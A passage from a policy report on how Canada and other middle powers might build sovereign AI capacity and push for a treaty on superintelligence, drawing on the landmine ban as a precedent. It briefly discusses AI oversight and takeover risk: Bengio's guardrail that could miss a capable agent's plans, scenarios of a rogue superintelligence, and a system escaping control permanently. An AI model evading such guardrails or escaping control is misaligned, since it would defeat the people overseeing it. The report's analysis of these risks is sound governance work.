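Canada could pass a law that only requires developers to hand over copies of existing documents without much bargaining power, since such a law is easy to comply with. Stricter rules would take more. If a developer threatened to withdraw its models rather than obey a safety order, a government whose hospitals and banks had no other supplier would probably back down. Some advocates therefore think middle powers need their own AI capability before anyone will heed their rules. The adviser in Ottawa who expected nothing to happen if Carney called for a pause blamed Canada's lack of chips.

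How good a fallback model must be depends on the job. A model a year behind the best could summarise case files or answer letters from taxpayers, but it would be a poor substitute in cyber-defence, where attackers may have the newest model.

### The alliance with Germany

On 8 December 2025 Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, announced a Digital Alliance between their countries. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) lists possible subjects for a later agreement on AI, including computing infrastructure, AI safety and frontier AI. The ministers signed that agreement, a declaration of intent, in Munich on 14 February 2026 and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance the same day, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign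 Technology Alliance* (2026). TahawulTech's *Canada and Germany sign AI declaration* reports that the two governments want to expand secure computing capacity, support research and its commercial use, and train more specialists.

A declaration of intent does not itself commit money. The most definite early deliverable was a joint call for research proposals on quantum computing and quantum sensing, planned for January 2026, according to BABL AI's *Canada Expands AI, Quantum and Digital Cooperation With the UK and Germany*.

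Digital Watch's *Canada and Finland set out sovereign technology and AI cooperation agenda* reports that the two countries intend to explore Finnish membership in the alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) commits Canada and Norway to explore, but not yet to undertake, joint work on frontier models with safety as a founding principle. If this led to a shared model, the project would combine work on capability and safety.

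Solomon returned to Berlin at the start of November. EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026) reported that the talks centred on AI safety and shared standards, and that he announced no new funding terms or deadlines. The summary of *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026), from his own department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, mentions AI sovereignty and European cooperation but not safety.

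Wildberger told The Logic that Canada and Europe each lack the scale to compete alone, and that one aim of the alliance is to help companies find partners across the Atlantic. He gave the example of SAP, a German software company that sells AI models and applications to businesses jointly with Cohere. The alliance has made more progress on that aim, because Cohere has since agreed to merge with a German developer.

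### What the Montreal summit settled

Carney hosted the EU's leaders in Montreal on 29 and 30 October 2026. They launched an "Alliance for the Future" and agreed to work towards making Canada the EU's first associate member, on terms they have yet to settle. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) separates what the two sides have finished from what they will negotiate "over the coming months", which helps show how much of the AI programme exists.

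The main pooling effort completed so far is in supercomputing, where Canada became the 39th participating state of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a funding agency created under EU law. The agency pools European and national money to buy supercomputers, and members get access to them and can join its research projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). The network has 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", which offer computing and support to researchers and companies (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). Canadians can now apply to use JUPITER, a powerful supercomputer in Germany.

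Other plans are at very different stages:

| Project | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC membership | In force | Canadian users must apply for time |
| Stake in Cohere | Committed | Up to C$1.6 billion, paid in stages |
| Canada's own public AI supercomputer | Programme open | C$890 million; Ottawa expects to name the lead organisation in early 2027 |
| Next Horizon Europe research programme | To be negotiated | Canada has been associated with the current one since 2024 |
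| Transatlantic data cable | First steps | Would give Canada and Europe a direct route for data |
| Sovereign cloud, computing and AI models | Announced | The leaders promised joint work |
| Canada–Germany alliance | Declaration of intent | Covers computing, research and training |

McLauchlan notes that the cable would matter for sovereignty because roughly 80 per cent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. Canada and the European Union made the promise about cloud services and models in their *Joint Statement* (2026), where their leaders also said they aim to bring their standards closer together.

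Canada and the EU have made progress on one older promise. In December 2025 they agreed to explore advanced models for the public good, including for monitoring extreme weather, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens Canada digital partnership*. In Montreal, Canada agreed to contribute to Destination Earth, the European Commission's project to predict such weather using a detailed digital copy of the planet. The project is scientifically useful but gives no one leverage over a frontier developer.

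### Ottawa buys into Cohere

The largest sum went to a company, Cohere. On the first day of the summit, Carney committed the government to buying up to C$1.6 billion of the company's shares, or about US$1.14 billion by the conversion in Chang (2026), *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*. The private investors include Nvidia, the American chipmaker; Bell, a Canadian telecoms company; and Germany's Schwarz Group. Cohere says the whole round could reach $7 billion, according to Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*. If it does, Ottawa would supply less than a quarter of the money.

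Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, focuses more on businesses and governments than on consumers (AFP, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, 2026). In April it announced its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha (Karadeglija, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*, 2026). McLauchlan describes the deal as Cohere "effectively acquiring" the German firm. A Canadian company with German investors and engineers is a more solid result of the partnership than any of the ministers' statements.

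The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out what the company has to do in return:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and graduates
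- "keep working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the safe development and use of advanced AI

The first two conditions have numbers and a date, but the last could mean either a full examination of every new model or a meeting twice a year.

The investment also won't end Canada's dependence on American suppliers. Cohere may keep its headquarters in Toronto, but it will still train its models on chips designed in the United States, and the US government could restrict those chips as it restricted Anthropic's models. The investment does protect Canada against suddenly losing access to a particular American model.

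### How far ahead the leaders are

In Montreal, Solomon said that joining EuroHPC meant "access to a compute power no one can build alone". That may be true of any single middle power, but the largest companies already build that much themselves. According to Liz Kendall's figures, five American companies raised their share of the world's AI computing power from about 60 to 70 per cent in a year. Everyone else's share therefore fell by about a quarter, from roughly 40 to 30 per cent, even if they bought more chips.

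JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each able to perform around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision used for training. If a training run achieved 40 per cent of that speed and had the whole machine to itself, it would take roughly four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. A run 25 times as large, the size leading developers would reach after two years of fivefold annual growth, would take more than eight years. Both runs would take longer in practice, because scientists across Europe compete for time on JUPITER.

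Canadian investment is also small by the standards of frontier AI. Ottawa's entire stake in Cohere would cover the computing for two frontier training runs at the cost Bengio and colleagues estimated, or perhaps one next-generation run. The C$1.7 billion Cohere must commit to infrastructure by 2030 is about an eighth of what Meta has committed to a single data centre in Alberta.

A middle power can still have a good model, but for these reasons the projects now under way are unlikely to produce one at the frontier.

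### Bengio's case for trying anyway

In October 2025, Yoshua Bengio told Hemmadi that it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that it is too late to catch up, and that middle powers could compete at the frontier if they worked together. He said that whoever controls advanced AI may be able to dominate the world, and that if Canada could not compete, its democracy could be weakened and its firms wiped out.

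That is mainly an argument about the stakes. It gives Canada a strong reason to catch up, but doesn't show that it can. Better support for Bengio comes from China, whose companies built competitive models despite attracting a small fraction of the private investment that American companies did. A coalition could hope to repeat this with clever engineering. But China has a single government behind the effort and a very large domestic industry, while the coalition would have to get a dozen finance ministries to agree on a budget.

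Bengio also called for Canada, the EU and others to develop safer and more ethical AI systems together. He has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on one. According to Hemmadi, LawZero's AI would help researchers and could also keep other AI systems in check.

Bengio calls the design "Scientist AI". It would only explain and predict, and unlike an agent, it would have no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action, such as deleting a hospital's backup files, would cause serious harm. If the estimate was above a limit that people had set, the agent could not go ahead.

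A small, cheap guardrail may not detect what a much more capable agent is planning, so LawZero may need a great deal of computing power itself. The C$150 million that Canada has promised for Bengio's work on safer AI is only about a fifth of the computing cost of one frontier training run. The companies that build agents must also choose to install the guardrail, or governments must require them to.

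Still, of the capability projects, this one fits a safety coalition best. If the guardrail worked, OpenAI or Google could use it without Canada having to overtake either of them.

### A laboratory that countries own together

A more ambitious option is a frontier laboratory run by several governments. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published a design for one, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people at most mental work.

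The states that sign up to MAGIC would fund the laboratory together and share its benefits fairly. The laboratory would be highly secure, put safety first, and be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, but companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy and his co-authors deliberately did not address whether governments would accept such a moratorium or which laws would enforce it.

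The safety of this design depends mostly on the moratorium, because a laboratory with no competitors can take an extra year over its tests. Middle powers could build the laboratory but could not impose the moratorium, since the companies that would have to stop are in the United States and China. Without the moratorium, MAGIC would face the same pressure to hurry as other developers.

The cost of a middle-power version would depend mostly on computing. One next-generation training run is projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion, or $50 million to $500 million per country if split equally among the 20 countries behind the Call for Control. Moldova could not afford that, so Germany, Canada and a few others would have to pay much more. They would also need to cover salaries, failed experiments and the following year's model.

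The members would then have to decide who could stop the project. A sensible rule would let their safety institutes veto the next stage of training if a model failed the institutes' tests, a power they don't have over any other developer. The rule would be hard to keep, because every member would have spent a great deal of money on the model by then.

No coalition of governments is building such a laboratory. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, is closer to trying. In June, AI Alliance (2026) announced that BharatGen would anchor India's role in Project Tapestry, a coalition of organisations that wants to develop more capable frontier AI and strengthen sovereignty. Tapestry's members can pool research but cannot make rules for anyone else.

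### The case for winning at deployment

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that middle powers should leave the race for bigger models to others, because building the most advanced model is neither realistic nor necessary for them. They write that a nearly as advanced model is good enough for almost every use in factories, hospitals or shipping, and that the benefits go to whoever deploys such models on a large scale.

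They propose a partnership between Britain and Canada with five parts:

1. a jointly funded programme to get military AI into use
2. shared procurement, standards and verification
3. joint testing and evaluation
4. shared military trials and war games
5. exchanges of staff, with better pay for specialists in government

The second part, buying together, would help a safety coalition most. Two governments that buy together can refuse any model whose developer won't let their institutes test it, and the developer has more to lose than if only one government refused. Joint buying doesn't require a supercomputer, and the coalition could add members one at a time. Britain and Canada have made a small start on the third and fifth parts with their October agreement, which covers regular exchanges between experts and a possible loan of staff.

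McDonald and his co-authors call safety the "tracks" on which adoption progresses. That is true of a hospital that won't use a tool its doctors distrust, but it is less convincing for their military programme. The programme's investment committee would back "high-risk, high-reward projects" and aim for rapid deployment.

Their plan also has a drawback that they barely discuss. The more deeply a country builds foreign models into its economy, the more it loses by refusing one. If Canada won the deployment race with American models, it would find it harder to enforce a safety rule against an American company. Governments could limit this problem by requiring every important system to be able to switch to another model, and by testing the switch from time to time.

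The paper lists Google DeepMind among Britain's strengths, as the only leading Western frontier laboratory outside the United States. But Google owns it, and the British government could not direct its research.

### Four approaches to sovereign AI

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from Chatham House, accepts that some dependence on American and Chinese technology is unavoidable. It recommends four ways for a country to gain more control:

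- **Specialise** in one part of the global AI supply chain.
- **Align** with one of the two superpowers.
- **Share sovereignty** with other countries to gain influence.
- **Hedge** by using AI from several countries.

These approaches differ greatly in how much they would help a coalition on guardrails. Specialising gives the most bargaining power if others cannot replace the product, as with Dutch chipmaking machines. Aligning can secure access to models, but makes it harder to restrain the superpower that supplies them. Hedging protects a country from being cut off, but does little to make the models safer.

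Canada mainly shares sovereignty, with Germany and the EU, while relying on the United States for most advanced AI. It has no speciality comparable to the Dutch one. Safety research might become one if every developer turned out to need Bengio's guardrail.

Lindsay Newman, an associate fellow at Chatham House, doubts that governments are the right players to watch. Carney had told middle powers to get a seat at the table, but Newman argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) that private companies already had one. She points out that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP and above Japan's, and that governments now depend on private firms for satellites, military planning and defence against cyberattacks. She says middle powers are "only tangentially playing" in AI.

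The comparison with GDP is misleading. Market value is what investors will pay for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Nvidia also cannot tax anyone or pass a law. The events of June are a better test of Newman's argument, and they count against it. The US commerce secretary made Anthropic switch off its newest models with one letter. Newman herself mentions that the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The American government still has power over AI companies when it chooses to use it. Her argument fits middle powers much better, because they have to negotiate with these companies as customers.

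### Does the money buy any safety?

Canada's spending on capability is much larger than its spending on safety. The stake in Cohere could reach 16 times the Canadian AI Safety Institute's combined C$100 million budget, and more than ten times the sum for Bengio's work. Capability and safety work compete for chips, the few people who understand frontier models, and ministers' attention. They do not compete for every dollar, because the government may one day sell its Cohere shares at a profit.

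Cohere doesn't add much competitive pressure to the AI race yet. It has not trained a model above California's threshold, and OpenAI is unlikely to cut short a safety test to compete with it. This could change if the investment succeeds, since the government expects Cohere to develop "far more advanced models".

A more immediate risk is that Ottawa will be lenient with a company it partly owns. Something similar happened in Europe in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU's AI Act should rely on self-regulation for the most general models instead of binding duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were lobbying against those duties at the time. The French and German governments did not own their national champions, but wanted them to succeed. Canada is about to become a large shareholder in the company that is absorbing one of the two.

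Ottawa could also use its stake in Cohere to promote safety. It will pay for its shares in stages and expects regular reports on jobs and investment. It could make each payment conditional on Cohere giving the Canadian AI Safety Institute every major model before release, with enough time and access to test it. The institute would gain experience in running frontier-style tests, which it seems to lack. Canada could do this without a new law, Washington's consent or a coalition. It could then ask Germany and France to put the same condition on the public money they give their own developers.

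## Proposals for a treaty, and the precedent of the landmine ban

A government's refusal to buy an untested model does not stop an American or Chinese company from training it, so some advocates want a treaty that would. In the most ambitious version of the middle-power idea, a coalition would write binding limits on the most dangerous AI development, begin without the United States and China, and then press both to join. Canada led a similar effort in 1997, when it persuaded most of the world's governments to ban anti-personnel landmines while the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

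### The Canadian proposal

The Canadian version comes from Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. On 26 March 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios for 2030 that the group considered. Three of them involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at mental work.

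| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall: roughly today's capabilities, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber-defences |
| Precarious precipice: advanced AI short of human level | Disruption, and people gradually losing their role in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable ASIs | War between AI powers | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
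| Hyperpower: a single controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that the ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI: at least one that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to have a plan for each of these scenarios, including those in which somebody builds ASI within five years. The scenarios are not forecasts. A country could handle the first largely alone, but the last three require international cooperation.

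Their most far-reaching recommendation is that nobody should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) or ASI until a "legitimate and qualified" process has found the global risk tolerable. Scientists would estimate the risks and benefits of a proposed system, and political leaders, after consulting citizens, would decide how much risk to accept. Keeping the two tasks separate makes sense because a scientist may be able to estimate that a system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but has no special authority to decide that this risk is acceptable.

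Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that such a rule needs the cooperation of the governments with jurisdiction over the leading companies. If those governments refuse, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other countries to build the foundations of an agreement that the AI powers could join later. Canada would plan for superintelligence now, help scientists define the thresholds above which a developer needs permission, and start work on the agreement with other willing countries. Cass-Beggs made the case for a coalition of willing middle powers at *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, a public event held by Trajectory Labs in Toronto. The plan depends on Canada's "points of leverage", which the programme left for the audience to discuss.

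The idea of a treaty has some support in Parliament. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois members have backed, asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence. The Network for Strategic Analysis's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* says more than 30 MPs and senators, in a Parliament of 448 seats, have called superintelligence a national security priority. The government has not adopted ControlAI's proposal.

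### A treaty that middle powers would start

A more detailed design already exists for a treaty that middle powers would sign first. Its aim is to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing ASI, and it relies mainly on trade:

1. Countries sign, but the treaty takes effect only once its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Early members therefore do not have to confront a superpower alone.
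2. Members accept limits and inspections on their own AI development. The design leaves these to a separate verification framework, such as the one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.
3. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
4. If an outsider crosses an agreed red line, all members impose the same penalty at once. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation.
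5. In extreme cases, members treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

Countries would join because staying out becomes more damaging as the coalition grows. Eventually either superpower could badly hurt the other by joining, and the one still outside would be isolated.

The 20 countries behind the Call for Control, together with the rest of the EU, produce roughly a quarter of the world's output, so they would pass the first threshold. But they have less than a tenth of the world's people. India, with about 18 per cent, could take them past the second threshold by itself, but it did not sign even the non-binding call.

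A serious weakness of the design is that the United States could deal with members one at a time, for example by offering the Netherlands a tariff exemption for leaving. Heavy penalties for leaving would discourage this, but would also discourage countries from joining. Trade pressure also has to work early, because a superpower that believed it was a year from ASI might accept enormous losses to build it first.

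The self-defence clause is the least convincing part. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and an AI training run in Texas hardly fits that description. None of the 20 countries has nuclear weapons of its own, so a threat of force against the United States or China would not be credible anyway.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that France, the United Kingdom and the EU, or any other willing nations, start a coalition and open it to everyone early on. They would announce "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds for acting against dangerous projects, rather than agree on red lines with fixed penalties. Ambiguity might stop developers from working right up to the limit, but it would also let a nervous member argue that nobody had crossed the limit.

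### Why MIRI puts the United States and China at the centre

MIRI's own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts with the United States and China and argues that any halt must cover every country. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

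The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

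Verification depends on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a hidden group that small could do little training.

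Algorithms are harder to control than chips, so the draft also bans some research. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban. MIRI's *Summary* explains that if a country kept building ASI despite sanctions, other states could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues would keep the council small so it could act quickly, but they expect to add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands might qualify because of its chipmaking machines, but Canada would have a weaker claim. Other states would join for security and access to permitted computing, or because the two superpowers pressed them to.

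These states would also have to give something up. The German supercomputer JUPITER could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 29 hours if one project used the whole machine at 40 per cent of its rated speed, so inspectors would need to watch it constantly. Cohere would probably have to abandon the more advanced models that Ottawa has just invested in.

Scher and colleagues are right that US and Chinese participation would decide whether a halt worked, but their draft includes no way to obtain it, and they admit that the political will does not exist. The middle-power design is at least meant to create some. Somewhat encouragingly, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and it urges Washington to avoid provoking such a race.

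Delay makes a halt harder. Scher and colleagues thought their limits would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but warned that further progress could weaken them. AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, according to Rendall and colleagues, and the draft would leave existing agents in use. A freeze signed in 2027 would therefore leave researchers with much better tools for finding the next breakthrough than one signed in 2025.

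William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, wants middle powers to build agreements on new technology, but insists on tough inspections for anything with military uses. In *The Future of Multilateralism*, Hague (2026) argues that without such inspections, arms control harms the states that keep their word while their adversaries cheat. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. He also thinks research done now could make later inspections cheaper and less likely to expose secrets. Canada could fund that research without persuading anyone to sign a treaty.

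### Chipmaking machines and materials

A coalition would have the most bargaining power in the supply chain for chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the industry, shows how few firms control each step:

| Step | Concentration | Home of the leading firms | Signed the Call for Control or Paris Call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML makes all of them | Netherlands | Both |
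| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | 92 per cent in Taiwan | Taiwan | Neither |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms make all of it | South Korea, United States | Neither |
| Chipmaking equipment overall | Five firms have 70 per cent | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Netherlands both, Japan the Paris Call |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms have 90 per cent | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Japan the Paris Call, Germany the Call for Control |
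| AI accelerators | One firm has about 86 per cent | United States | Neither |

The Dutch government already decides who may buy ASML's best machines, and has kept them out of China since 2019, largely because the United States urged it to. Using this power to enforce a safety treaty would be more complicated, because OpenAI and Google do not buy the machines. The Netherlands would have to tell TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, that it would get no new machines or spare parts unless it stopped making chips for developers that rejected the treaty. The threat would hurt Taiwan first, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

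It would also work slowly. Factories could keep using the machines they have, and developers already own enormous numbers of chips. Given several years, both superpowers could build more of the supply chain at home.

Materials are another possible source of pressure. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and a shortage of one can halt production, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three such chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. But South Korean factories kept running, and the government funded new domestic suppliers.

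American retaliation could be severe. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, three of the five leading equipment makers, are American, and a factory needs their machines as well as ASML's to make advanced chips. ASML also builds light sources for its machines in San Diego. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that no actor in this chain is fully autonomous. Each side could therefore stop the other's production, but the Netherlands is much smaller and also relies on the United States for its defence.

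Forethought, a research organisation, considers a bolder threat, in which middle powers would sell chips and equipment to China instead of the United States unless they got access to American frontier models. It acknowledges that this is far outside mainstream politics. The threat would also be self-defeating for a safety coalition, since carrying it out would speed up China's AI development while restraining that of the United States.

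### Markets, energy, talent and legitimacy

The EU has the largest market in any likely coalition, and its AI law already lets it order a dangerous model off sale. Under a treaty, many more countries could threaten to do the same. Canada has recently faced American retaliation in a similar dispute. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, a 3 per cent levy that fell mainly on large American technology companies. Carney's government dropped the tax two days later. A ban on leading American models would matter far more to Washington than that tax did, so Canada could expect a harsher response.

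Canada, Norway and the Gulf states have energy that AI developers need. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, argue that the location of new electricity supplies will influence where companies develop AI and who owns it. A host country could supply power only to data centres that obey the treaty. Cutting off electricity exports to the United States would be riskier. When Ontario put a 25 per cent surcharge on the power it sold to three American states in March 2025, Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after it began.

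Talent is harder to use, because governments do not own researchers. Canada and Britain train many of the best, but American companies employ a large share of them. A treaty could bar citizens of member countries from working on prohibited projects abroad. That would put pressure on laboratories with many foreign staff, but Washington could offer those people citizenship in response. Attracting researchers with money and visas would provoke less retaliation, though it would do more to help a coalition with testing and verification than to slow the leading companies.

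Legitimacy is the easiest source of influence to use. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot trust each other's claims about AI, capable states between them, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, can mediate and certify. Yoshua Bengio, whose Safety Report has kept China involved, is a good Canadian candidate for such work. But an inspector has to be neutral as well as competent, and Beijing might reasonably doubt Canada's neutrality because Canada shares intelligence with the United States and owns part of an AI developer.

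None of this would let middle powers stop the superpowers' AI programmes quickly. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could apply the most pressure, so Canada would be asking other countries to take most of the risk. Of those four, only the Netherlands has signed the Call for Control.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House expects no binding agreement under present conditions. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry through a treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' models and training. Middle powers are less willing to push for strict rules because they worry about losing access to the best AI. Better-designed summits will not fix this, but a disaster might, because it would make the harm of doing nothing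 obvious and leave governments less able to block an agreement.

They point to Chernobyl, where a nuclear reactor exploded in 1986, and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They cite COVID-19 as a cautionary example because countries responded separately despite a common danger. Crises tend to produce good rules only where institutions and expertise already exist.

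Chernobyl supports this quite well. Even after that disaster, states agreed on reporting accidents long before they agreed on how to run the plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957, and governments used it to adopt a convention within five months of the explosion that required early notice of accidents that could affect other countries. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994.

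Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare treaty texts in advance, with agreed red lines, and to give their safety institutes formal powers for emergencies. They also recommend tools for shutting models down and private channels between rival governments, like the Cold War hotlines. Middle powers could do much of this now, whether or not the superpowers help.

The incidents of summer 2026 partly tested their argument. The leaders behind the Call for Control responded with non-binding requests, perhaps because the incidents did too little visible damage. But Støre and Stubb also had no finished treaty to put before the other governments, the kind of preparation Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended six months earlier.

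Relying on a crisis to prompt a treaty is dangerous when the feared event is loss of control. Governments could write better rules after Chernobyl because the accident ended. If an AI system escaped control permanently, a treaty drafted in advance would be of no use. The argument for relying on a crisis is stronger for cyberattacks or financial failures, which could frighten governments without ending their ability to respond.

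### How Canada led the landmine ban

Landmines killed and maimed civilians for decades before a treaty banned them. Two international forums could have negotiated a ban, but both worked by consensus, so any member could block it. According to Kamnerdrat's *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026), a review conference in May 1996 made only small technical changes to the existing rules.

Canada bypassed both forums. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. A core group of mostly small and medium-sized countries, including Austria and Norway, developed the text at meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Brussels and Oslo. In Oslo, delegates could adopt it by a two-thirds vote, so no government had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for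 mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused.

Campaigners had unusual influence. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Red Cross commented on drafts during the negotiations. Human Rights Watch and a veterans' group challenged armies' claim that mines were militarily necessary. Doctors used evidence from Cambodia to show that most victims were civilians. In France, public anger helped push the government from the consensus forum into the Canadian process.

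All parties in Canada's House of Commons supported a landmine ban in a debate a week before the signing (openparliament.ca, 1997). In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 countries signed the treaty. It took effect in 1999 and bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Hermon and Siekierski (2026), in *Executive Summary*, note that observers credit it with smaller stockpiles, more mine clearance and fewer civilian casualties.

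Treaty members have destroyed more than 40 million stockpiled mines, according to a senator speaking in the Senate of Canada's *The Ottawa Treaty* (2025). MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that teams cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025. The ban even influenced the United States, which never joined. The country exported no anti-personnel mines for 32 years, until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor (2025).

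### The withdrawals

That restraint weakened when members near Russia felt threatened. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the country is at war. The three Baltic states were out by the end of December, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine cannot leave while it is at war, so it is trying to suspend the treaty, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful.

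More than 160 countries remain in the landmine ban, but mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Syria and the civil war in Myanmar, which never joined the ban.

Finland's decision to leave the mine ban is the most instructive for AI. The treaty did not bind Russia, Finland's most dangerous neighbour. Eight months after Finland left, its president helped to launch the Call for Control. Estonia and Latvia also left the ban and signed the call. All three countries evidently still believe in international limits, but they have shown that they will leave a treaty when a rival outside it becomes frightening enough. A member of an AI treaty could face the same choice if China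 or Russia gained a military advantage from a system that the treaty prohibited.

### Where the analogy fails

Some of the method Canada used to ban landmines would also work for AI. The UN Security Council cannot adopt binding limits on AI over an American veto, much as the old forums could not ban mines. A group of willing states could again leave the blocked forum, set a deadline and let experts help with the text. Norway was in the core group in 1997 and helped to start the Call for Control in 2026, so some diplomatic habits from the landmine negotiations may remain.

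Campaigners have tried to repeat the landmine ban's success with autonomous weapons, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, has not obtained a treaty. Kamnerdrat blames divisions among the campaigners, weak support from governments, and the lack of visible victims, since opponents can dismiss a future harm as science fiction. Canada did not lead that effort. *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* describes Canada's approach as one of "studied ambiguity". Frontier AI now has documented incidents, which make the danger easier to demonstrate, but a break-in at a software company does not move the public as much as a child injured by a landmine does.

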